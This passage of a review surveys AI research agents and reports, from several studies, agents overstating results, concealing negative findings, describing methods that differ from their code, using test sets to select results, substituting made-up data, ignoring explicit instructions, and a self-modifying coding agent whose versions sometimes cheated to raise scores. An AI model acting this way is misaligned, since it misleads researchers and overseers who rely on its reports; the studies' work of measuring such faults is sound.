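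But the two kinds of reviewer made opposite errors. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers it should have rejected, while human reviewers accepted 17%. Lu and colleagues also used the Automated Reviewer to show that the system's papers improve with newer models and more computation. Leniency alone would not create that trend, but a good score from such a lenient reviewer is weak evidence that a paper deserves publication.

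### One acceptance from three submissions

Lu and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to I Can't Believe It's Not Better, a workshop on negative results and the limits of deep learning at the ICLR 2025 conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that AI had written some of the 43 papers but not which ones.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as they had planned to do with every submission. The other two papers did not reach the threshold.

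People selected the papers but did not edit them. They gave the system the workshop's theme, filtered its output at each stage and chose the final three. They looked for papers that suited the theme, were correctly formatted and came with code that ran and did what the idea required. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports that people picked three ideas out of 40. Lu and colleagues argue that the system would have produced the same papers without this filtering, but at a greater total cost. That is true, but the system would then have had to find those papers among all the others it produced.

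The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three average papers would have earned about two acceptances. The main conference accepted 32%. When Lu and colleagues reviewed the three papers themselves, they judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference. Common faults in the system's work include underdeveloped ideas, code that implements ideas incorrectly, weak methods, repeated figures and inaccurate citations.

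### Faults hidden in the workflow

A reviewer who reads only the finished paper can't tell how many experiments the system ran or why it reported the ones it did. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined how such choices are made in two systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, which writes its own code. To rule out memorised answers, they invented a task in which a program must accept or reject rows of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as requiring exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. Because they controlled the data, they could test for one fault at a time.

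They first tested how each system chose benchmarks, by offering it 20 datasets of varying difficulty, under random names and in random order, and asking it to pick four. When they also gave The AI Scientist the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest group, compared with 18% without the scores. Agent Laboratory did not favour easy datasets, but in about four runs out of five it picked the first four on the list.

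To test for data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A method without access to those labels should then score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system used the test labels during training, but The AI Scientist reported scores above the limit in five of 20 runs, including three perfect scores. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with made-up data, and its papers did not always disclose this.

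The test for misuse of metrics used two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many colours. Luo and colleagues corrupted the test labels so that one measure came out lower, to see whether the systems would report only the higher one. They found no sign of deliberate cherry-picking, but the systems chose measures arbitrarily. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs in which the instructions listed it first, whether or not it was the higher one. The AI Scientist sometimes replaced both measures with others.

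Selective reporting was the clearest fault. Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments and ranked the experiments in each set by their training and validation results, which researchers may properly use to choose a method. The test scores originally followed the same order, but Luo and colleagues then reversed them and changed nothing else. A sound system would still choose the same experiment, because test results should not affect the choice. The AI Scientist never picked the lowest-ranked experiment before the reversal but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems were using the test set to select results, so the scores in their papers were no longer held-out scores.

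These faults are hard to detect from a paper alone. An AI auditor that saw only the papers was right 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. With the code and logs, it was right 74% of the time, though it flagged 30% of the sound projects. Luo and colleagues planted some of the faults by hand, so the auditor might do better or worse on natural ones. Conference reviewers mainly judge the paper, so one set of good reviews can't establish that the research behind it was sound.

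### Four attempts and one accepted paper

Developers seldom describe their failed projects in detail, but Trehan and Chopra documented four attempts to produce a paper with AI, three of which failed. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan and evaluate the research and Claude Code to write the programs and the papers. In the first attempt, the goal was to train software players to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi. Claude Code kept returning to an outdated version of the game software, even after it was told to use another, and wrote only a skeleton of the method.

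The second project was to combine a planning method with a model of an unpredictable environment. After an hour, the program had completed less than 1% of its training steps. Claude Code then replaced the planning method, which was the point of the project, with a standard one. The test was also too easy, because both the new method and the one it was meant to beat avoided nearly every accident.

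In the third, the agent rebuilt a well-known system as a baseline, the existing method that researchers compare a new one against. It mistakenly trained this baseline with rewards of zero. The baseline performed 95% below its established level, so beating it would not have shown that a new method was better.

The fourth project tested whether inconsistent answers could reveal a jailbreak, a prompt that tries to get round a model's safety training. The method missed 85–98% of jailbreaks. The system then turned the project into a study of why the method failed, and found that well-trained models refuse in almost the same words each time, so their answers look consistent. The paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors. The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers rated it a borderline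 accept, while the third AI reviewer gave it a strong accept and found no significant weaknesses.

Trehan and Chopra rated the experiments and the writing as at least 95% AI work. However, they chose this idea because it looked easy to carry out, and they noticed meaningless outputs that the agents missed. They also edited the draft in two rounds with Claude Code, partly to tone down its claims. Their account covers four ideas and has no controlled comparisons, so it helps show how such projects fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

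### Six days on an unpublished question

Peer review is an unreliable test of research ability even when everyone is honest. Two NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers they both judged. Developers can also generate many papers cheaply and report only the accepted ones.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a different method, which they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review the agent's answer. The agent cannot look up the findings online, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the idea came from co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute.

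The two test questions came from NeurIPS submissions. One was whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables such as clinical records. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell, but not when the data changed harmlessly. The alarm also had to make use of a feature specific to models of this kind.

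Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had $3,000 for model calls, separate credits for graphics processors, and five days, which the team later extended to six. The agents could search the web, start subagents, and check how much time and money they had left. One subagent acted as a reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and the agents could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. People also repaired a bug in the scaffold and asked for a more readable final draft, but they gave no help with the research questions.

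The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce their results. When four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. The human authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

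The finished papers were still poor. On a six-point scale, the personality paper received a 2 (reject) and the TabPFN paper a 1 (strong reject). Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded from their failure that no such signal could work. Nguyen also thought the simpler alarm the agent recommended largely repeated earlier work.

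David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, found its methods hard to understand and saw no practical advantage over an existing approach. But Africa credited the paper with one surprising result, that a model could learn the style of harmful answers without starting to behave harmfully.

### Where the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs for the causes and found five recurring failures. One was poor judgement about how much evidence a publishable paper needs. The personality agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but after five hours it had some positive results from the first and dropped the other two. It studied five hand-picked traits, such as formality and cheerfulness, and measured them mainly by counting words typical of each. Since it had also trained the model on texts full of such words, a high count could exaggerate how well the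 method worked. The TabPFN agent relied mostly on artificial changes to its data and tried naturally changing data only at the end.

The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. In 15 rounds of revision, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. For instance, it told the personality agent that hand-picked traits made its test too easy. That agent ran some stronger experiments, one of which overturned the paper's main claim, but both agents mostly answered serious objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Africa observed that the hypotheses became less interesting as the agent discarded one after another.

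Neither agent started over when its approach failed. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it set out to write a paper arguing that no such approach would work. It could have handed the problem to a subagent with no record of the earlier failures, but the agents rarely did this. The instructions may have contributed, because they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

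The personality agent spent just over a third of its budget for model calls, and the TabPFN agent spent about 40%. One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models misjudge what they can do in an hour because they learn from human data. An agent can read and revise a paper hundreds of times in the time a person might need for one careful revision.

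As the runs went on, the agents also stopped following some explicit instructions. They acknowledged the rules about exploration time early on but later ignored them. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review. One agent never used its single credit for the strongest outside reviewing tool.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers look better. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught every case. The agents openly described the limitations of their papers, and Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for this.

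### A second model and a sample of two

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, with the same limits on time and spending. The experiments were again too small, the paper made no new contribution and its figures had formatting errors. This agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way from the earlier runs. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying one hypothesis after another, and left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It did find and use a dataset with a natural shift, an improvement on the earlier runs. The published author reviews cover only the two Opus papers, so this result rests on the research team's own assessment.

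Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would have both papers rejected in a quarter of such experiments. People's papers are often rejected too. At ICLR's acceptance rate of 32%, two submissions chosen at random would both be rejected 46% of the time. The reviews and the agents' logged behaviour are therefore more informative than the two verdicts.

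The reviewers may also have been biased. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. In a comment outside the formal review, Africa complained that the agent had missed the point of the human paper. That may be a fair objection to the agent's choice of direction, but research that takes another direction can still be good. One member of the core team had co-written the human TabPFN paper, and some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

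Kirgis and colleagues disclose these biases and have published the reviews. The AI reviews provide some independent support because the AI reviewers had no answer of their own that could bias them. However, these reviewers may reject everything, and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts.

### The same failures in 800 runs

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, studied many more projects in less depth. Their test, AutoResearchEval, has 100 tasks based on published papers in seven scientific fields. The agent is told what researchers knew before the paper and what puzzled them, but not the paper's method or findings. Seventy tasks are open-ended, and the other 30 have a measurable target. Eight agents each attempted every task once, for a total of 800 runs averaging about 92 steps.

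Experts read complete runs, noted what went wrong and grouped the faults into 45 patterns. A judge agent then looked for these patterns in all 800 runs, using the code, data and logs as well as the final reports. On 50 runs that people had also labelled, the judge's agreement with them was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It found 12,712 instances, or about 16 per run. Some of the most common were:

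| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Found a critical flaw in its own work but left the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |
| Overstated its results and concealed negative ones | 78.1% |
| Drew a conclusion that its method did not support | 77.5% |
| Described a method that differed from its code | 72.1% |
| Relied on shortcuts or circular tests | 69.0% |

Engineering problems such as crashes accounted for only 7.9% of the instances, which fits what Kirgis and colleagues found. In the most common pattern in the table, agents recognised a serious flaw and then failed to repair it, as they often did in the Kirgis study too.

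In one run, an agent compared a neural network with a simple, interpretable model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling needs. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network was hardly better than always predicting the average. In its own review, the agent wrote that the network was almost certainly broken and that the main finding was "therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a simple comparison with little effort, but it did neither and still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

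Another agent misjudged where to spend its effort. It had to estimate physical quantities in six problems, and its score was the average improvement over a reference method. It beat the reference method on four problems but scored −12.1 on another. The agent identified this as the main obstacle, made one unsuccessful attempt to fix it and then went back to a problem where it was already ahead. Its average rose only from −2.03 to −1.96.

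The two studies reached different findings on the agents' honesty. Fei and colleagues found overstated results and concealed failures in most runs, even though both studies used Opus 4.8. This may be partly because Fei and colleagues counted any overclaiming, whereas Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation that made a paper seem more convincing. The set-ups also differed, in that the agents in the six-day experiment had repeated outside reviews and explicit instructions to check their subagents' work. If those checks made the difference, better scaffolds could prevent some of the faults in the table.

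The counts have limits, since each agent attempted each task only once and the judge makes mistakes. We would also need the same count for human research to know which of these faults are specific to agents.

### Is judgement the limit?

Kirgis and colleagues attribute the poor papers mainly to weak judgement and a lack of creativity, though some of their co-authors would rather call the problem faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early idea. The agents might also have failed because of too small a budget, a poor scaffold or a model that is now outdated.

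A shortage of money can't explain the two main results, since both agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. It may have contributed to the failure of GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its budget, although that agent chose how to spend it. A shortage of time is harder to rule out, because the human authors worked for months. They also used far more computing power, and it is unclear what an agent would do with the same time and computing power. Kirgis and colleagues expect that it would write a longer paper with the same central weaknesses, because the Opus agents stopped exploring early.

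The scaffold may have done more harm. The bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personality run, and each restart erased part of the agent's working context. Kirgis and colleagues doubt this mattered much because the two papers were similarly poor. But the run with more restarts got the lower score, and two runs are too few to show whether the restarts mattered. Lost context could plausibly explain why agents forgot instructions. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% or 100% depending on how much of its earlier thinking the scaffold preserved.

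Other evidence suggests that the scaffold was not the main obstacle. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways in OpenAI's own scaffold. In the first experiment in AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, an agent running an earlier Claude model in a similar OpenClaw set-up had built and published a simple iPhone app, so the set-up could support a long engineering project. Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after their pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to solve the main problems.

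Fei and colleagues go further and attribute the failures to the models rather than the scaffolds, because the same patterns appeared in all eight agents. Their experiment can't support that conclusion, because no model ran in more than one scaffold. Six ran in Claude Code, one in Codex and one in Gemini CLI, so a weakness common to all three scaffolds would produce the same result. One possible shared weakness is that nothing in these systems requires the agent to act on its own review. Fei and colleagues suggest that a system could reject a report until the agent corrects either the result or the claim, but they did not test this.

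The quality of the work depends partly on the model and how much it reasons. In the pilot runs, Opus 4.8 without reasoning skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers than it did with extra-high reasoning. In AutoResearchEval, the share of runs with invented results ranged from 3% for both Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 to 36% for Qwen3.7-Max. Total faults varied much less, from about 14 per run for Opus 4.8 to 18 for Qwen3.7-Max. Better models may therefore stop inventing results well before they learn to repair a flawed study.

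Neither study included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. On OSWorld 2.0, Fable 5.1 completed about twice as many long office tasks as Opus 4.8, so results for Opus 4.8 may not hold for Fable 5.1. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They could not use Fable 5 as the researcher in the first round because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

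The models' weak judgement is the most likely main cause of the failures in these studies, though the scaffolds probably made them worse. It explains why agents with time and money left over kept polishing papers that their own reviewers had rejected. It also fits agents' better results on research with a fixed score, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, because the agent can use the score to decide which attempts to keep.

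Researchers could test this explanation by dividing the work differently. In one set of runs, a person would decide when to abandon an idea and what evidence would be convincing, and the agent would do everything else. In another, the agent would make those decisions too, but the scaffold would not let it finish until it had dealt with every serious flaw its reviewer found. If only the first change produced much better papers, the agent's judgement would be the main limit. If the second worked about as well, much of the problem would be the scaffold's design.

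## Large teams of agents in biology and mathematics

The agents that attempted open questions in machine learning handled the engineering well but often couldn't tell when to give up on an idea. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported results from much larger teams in biology and mathematics. About 950 of Anthropic's agents found an unfamiliar enzyme system in the DNA of viruses, and about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. People chose the problems, and outside researchers soon questioned how independently the agents had worked. A computer has checked the mathematical proof, but biologists still don't know what the enzyme system does.

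### How 950 agents searched DNA databases

Many biotechnology tools began as oddities in microbial DNA. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), researchers first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeated sequence in certain bacteria. They later learned that the repeats are part of an immune system. Between these repeats, a bacterium stores fragments of DNA from viruses that have attacked it. It copies the repeats and fragments into short RNA molecules, which guide a protein to cut matching virus DNA. Biologists later turned this mechanism into a tool for editing genes.

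Public databases hold billions of protein sequences, too many for experts to read. Researchers usually search them with programs that look for relatives of known systems and sort the results by features chosen in advance. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, all from Anthropic, point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that such programs miss any oddity their designers did not anticipate. The team wanted to know whether agents could notice oddities as an expert does.

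The test focused on reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In bacteria, the gene for one of these enzymes often sits beside the gene for a partner protein and a stretch of DNA that produces functional RNA, so the neighboring DNA is a good place to look for new systems.

According to a Chinese newspaper's summary of the announcement (张, 2026, *总编辑圈点丨人类仅给出高层检索方向，AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*), the search began with a single prompt asking Claude to find interesting new reverse transcriptases. The agents worked in parallel for 21 hours and used about 210 million tokens. They narrowed nearly 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20. One agent, reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme from a phage (a virus that infects bacteria), found a row of evenly spaced repeats. It compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and passed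 the system to people for review.

Anthropic calls the enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. The system consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long.

### What the laboratory confirmed

Anthropic's scientists then did the laboratory work and found that a phage with this system copies the array into large amounts of RNA while infecting *Staphylococcus* bacteria. The RNA appears as a set of distinct short molecules. The array is therefore active, which the agents could not have established from the DNA sequence alone.

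ART's purpose is still unknown. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the short RNAs direct the enzyme, but nobody has shown what the RNAs bind to or what the partner protein does. The comparison with CRISPR is based on the repeats and the short RNAs, and there is no evidence yet that ART can find, cut or edit a chosen piece of DNA. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT who reviewed the material, called it an exciting example of agents contributing to biology and said such arrays deserve further study.

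More agents could suggest experiments, but biologists would still have to run them. They could remove the array or the partner gene from the phage and see whether infection changes, or identify the molecules that attach to the short RNAs. If neither experiment showed an effect, they would have to try other conditions, because a system may matter only against certain bacteria or rival viruses.

### The Copenhagen researchers and the question of autonomy

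Anthropic said that Claude had made the discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists". That direction included picking the family of enzymes, supplying the database, building the scaffold and writing the opening prompt. People also reviewed the candidates and ran the experiments. The agents decided which enzymes to examine closely, and one of them recognised that the repeats were unusual.

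Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, soon objected that his team already knew about the system. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, which relays a New York Times story, the team had studied ART and related molecules for four years without publishing its findings. The team had also used Claude regularly for three years and shared important findings about the enzyme with it. Mestre wanted to know whether Claude had reached its conclusion by its own reasoning or had partly drawn on the team's work.

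In the CNN story *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), Mestre calls Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART. It also said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biology team could not see them. If that is right, the Copenhagen team found the system first and the agents later found it independently. The agents' work would then be less original than Anthropic believed, but they would still have matched a specialist team's discovery in less than a day of searching.

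The search records support part of Anthropic's account. Yoon and colleagues report that the agent identified the system by reading the DNA directly, and they traced this to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. But a model that had learned from the Copenhagen team's conversations might also have read the DNA and noticed the repeats, with a better idea of where to look. An outside auditor could check for this by searching the training data for the team's unpublished findings. Outsiders would also need the full prompts and records of any earlier failed searches to assess how much people steered the agents.

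### What OpenAI's agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, treating water or air as a continuous substance rather than a collection of molecules. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and meteorologists use them to forecast the weather. Mathematicians had long wondered whether the equations guarantee that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly will always continue to do so. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

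OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid initially at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it. Mathematicians call this a singularity or "blowup". The blowup occurs in a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into an ever longer, thinner thread.

The fluid's total energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. Kinetic energy depends on the amount of fluid and the square of its speed, so if the speed in the vortex doubles while the volume falls to an eighth, the region holds half as much energy as before. The proof also had to show that the outside force remains smooth, since an infinite force could easily produce infinite speed. The terms for acceleration, pressure and friction all become enormous near the singularity, and the agents had to find a motion in which they cancel almost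 exactly.

Real water can't move infinitely fast, so the result means the equations stop describing a real fluid under these conditions. They are no less useful for ordinary aircraft or weather. The official problem allows an outside force, so this proof is enough to settle it. On 20 November, the mathematicians Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that blowup can happen without an outside force, as Terence Tao reported on his blog.

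### How OpenAI organised the agents

OpenAI started the project on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It ran a new internal model on all the open Millennium Prize problems and several easier questions. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could message only agents in their own group. Some groups tried to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it.

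OpenAI's researchers changed the plan as results came in. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction, and proved that blowup can occur without an outside force. The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the other problems, and gave them the Euler result. They also replaced the model with a further-trained version during the run, and used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the rest.

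The winning group ran about 10,000 agents at once and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, roughly 600 times as many as the whole enzyme search used. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison estimates that the 300 billion tokens written across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million, although the internal model may cost more or less to run.

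OpenAI's announcement does not explain how the agents divided up the work within a group or which messages led to the proof. OpenAI also made no comparison with a smaller team given the same number of tokens. We therefore can't tell whether the problem required thousands of agents working together or a hundred with more time would have been enough.

### Who deserves credit for the proof

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, collaborated in a personal capacity. They built on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years for making the equations blow up with an outside force. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster began using the method about a year earlier and made slow progress until 15 August, when he and Alpöge proved blowup for the Euler equations. Their proof used a smooth outside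 force, whereas OpenAI's Euler result used none.

Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its effort only after information about this work had reached the company. He thinks a model given only the problem statement would not choose the outside-force route within days, because almost nobody else was pursuing it. He also says that OpenAI first told Alpöge that the proof had needed very little human input, but that it became clear during later calls that a whole team had worked on it. OpenAI offered to announce the two results together or, by Buckmaster's account, to let him alone write the paper on the Navier–Stokes proof. He declined. Buckmaster says he does not know whether OpenAI used his data.

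OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release, and says that nobody looked up user data. It acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force. OpenAI could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's Codex sessions had helped to improve its models, but considered this unlikely. According to Live Science (September 2026), the company also says that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months, which would include the August breakthrough, could not have influenced the model.

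OpenAI's account gives an ordinary explanation for the choice of route. The official problem has four versions, two of which allow an outside force, and the company gave those two to some of its groups. The rumour itself was still useful, because it suggested that problems long thought out of reach could now be solved and persuaded OpenAI to spend millions of dollars trying. Even if the agents saw nothing private, they could also read published mathematics, including human work on related equations.

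Axios notes that both disputes leave researchers unsure whether they can safely use a company's AI tools for unpublished work. Outsiders cannot easily verify a company's assurance when that company holds the conversations, the training data and the records of the run.

### Checking a proof and checking a biological claim

The dispute over credit does not affect whether the proof is correct. After the agents finished, GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating their argument into Lean and verifying it. Lean is a language in which a computer can check that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic, so mathematicians do not need to trust OpenAI or its agents. They still need to confirm that the statement proved in Lean matches the prize problem, but that statement is far shorter than the proof.

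Lean can verify a proof that people can barely read. Buckmaster described the first AI-written version of his and Alpöge's Euler proof as the worst he had ever read, yet they verified it in Lean a week after obtaining the result. He and Alpöge then worked around the clock to understand it. Mathematicians want to learn why a result is true and reuse the ideas elsewhere, but a Lean certificate does little to help them.

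No program can check a claim about what an enzyme does inside a virus. Errors can also enter before any experiment, when an agent collects its data. The computational biologist Laura Luebbert and colleagues asked several agents to retrieve virus sequences from a public database, using 120 realistic requests whose correct answers they had checked by hand. Average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%. One request about Ebola should have returned 266 sequences, but an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106 on its first attempt, 15 on its second and 5 on its third.

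Some of these errors would be easy to miss. Scientists use virus sequences to estimate when an outbreak began, and the correct set of sequences gave a start date of January 2014. One incomplete set gave 1922, which any expert would question. Another gave April 2014, which looks reasonable but could mislead a study of how the disease spread. When Luebbert's team gave the agents a dedicated retrieval program, every agent's accuracy rose above 90%, and the best reached 99.7%. A reliable tool can therefore remove much of this problem, but only for the steps it covers.

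Biological claims also differ in how easy they are to test. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes a project in which Claude designed small proteins that attach to chosen targets, as many drugs do. In a 48-hour session with up to 12,500 hours of graphics-processor time, the models decided where each protein should attach, ran existing design programs and screened the results. Outside firms then tested the designs. Such a test takes weeks but has a clear outcome, because the protein either binds or doesn't. What ART does is a much more open question, and a failed experiment would rule out only one possible function.

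### Kosmos and the estimate of six months

A large project also produces many intermediate claims, and experts can check a sample of those. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that analyses a dataset supplied by scientists. In each cycle, some agents write code to analyse the data while others read papers. They add their findings to a shared record, which the system uses to choose the next cycle's tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours and involves about 200 agent tasks, 1,500 papers and 42,000 lines of code. The final report links each statement to the code or paper behind it.

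Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three reports:

| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine findings | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

The interpretations were the least reliable, and they are often what a reader most wants from a report. If a conclusion depends on two analyses and one interpretation, and their errors are independent, all three are right about 42% of the time. The accuracy rate for interpretations is uncertain because the percentages imply a sample of just 19, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

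Scientists who worked with the system estimated that a 20-cycle run did as much as they could do in about six months. This is weak evidence of time saved, because only a few people gave estimates, they were collaborators on the project, and nobody timed a scientist doing the same work. People are also poor at guessing how long a task they haven't done would take. They may picture themselves reading all 1,500 papers, when an expert would have skipped most of them. The estimates also don't show how long it takes to find the one statement in five that is wrong.

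A better test would give the same dataset and question to scientists who had not seen the system's report. Other experts could then judge both sets of findings without knowing which came from the system, and compare the hours each side spent, including time spent on checking.

### Discovery or recall

An agent can also appear to make a discovery when it is repeating something from its training data. Three of Kosmos's seven featured findings matched results in manuscripts it had not read during its runs. Some of those manuscripts were unpublished, so the match suggests the system can reach the same conclusions as people from the same data. However, one was already online as a preprint and could have influenced the underlying model during training. The Copenhagen team's complaint raises the possibility that conversations with users could influence a model in the same way.

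The Navier–Stokes proof can't have come entirely from memory, because no proof was available to memorise. Researchers can create a similar situation in experimental science by inventing the laws an agent has to find. *NewtonBench* (2025) contains 324 such tasks in 12 areas of physics. It changes familiar laws, for example by altering how a force weakens with distance, so an agent that recites the textbook version gets the answer wrong. The agent has to choose the settings of a simulated experiment and work out the new formula from the measurements.

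The best models of 2025 could find some of these laws, but their success fell steeply when the systems became more complicated or the measurements contained even small errors. Letting the stronger models run code sometimes made them worse, because they began fitting a formula before exploring enough. The agent that studied personality traits also stopped exploring too early.

More recent models are much better at learning unfamiliar rules through trial and error, as their scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. But the games in that benchmark lack the random variation of laboratory experiments. Researchers could repeat the altered-law tests with current models, adding realistic noise, a limit on the number of experiments, and instruments that sometimes fail. If the agents still found the right laws, their success would be hard to explain by recall, and researchers would have more reason to trust them to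 plan real experiments.

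## The Darwin Gödel Machine: a coding agent that rewrites its own code

Unlike the agents that searched DNA databases and worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, the Darwin Gödel Machine edits the software that runs it. This coding agent repeatedly changes its own code, tests each new version on programming tasks and builds further versions from those that still work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that its score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Current models score above 90% with a much simpler scaffold, so the experiment is now mainly useful as evidence about the method, in particular whether the agent got better at improving itself or only collected useful changes.

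### One round, step by step

The run starts with one simple agent, a frozen language model in a short Python program with two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other shows or overwrites a whole file. This agent is the first entry in the archive, the stored collection of earlier versions.

At the start of each round, the system picks a parent from the archive and a task that the parent failed. Suppose the parent had to fix one line in a long file, but rewrote the entire file and damaged an unrelated function. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the record of this attempt, the parent's source code, the faulty fix and the test results. It is prompted to propose one improvement that would help with any software project, written as a request to a software engineer. In this case, it might propose a tool that replaces a few lines at a time.

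The parent then carries out the request on a copy of its own code, as it would any other programming job. The edited copy is called a child. The system tests the child on programming tasks and adds it to the archive only if it runs and can still edit code, because it needs that ability to produce children of its own. The child does not have to score higher than its parent.

In this experiment, the agent writes the changes to its own code, but a separate model, o1, selects what to change. Zhang and colleagues say the agent could in principle diagnose itself, and that they used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available at the time.

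The diagnosing model also sees the hidden tests that determine whether a fix is correct, so it could pass on hints about particular tasks. The team inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this. In a separate experiment, however, some versions cheated to raise their score.

### Which version becomes the parent

The selection rule favours versions with high scores and few children. If a version has a score *a* between 0 and 1, and *n* children that can edit code, its weight is

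*w* = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

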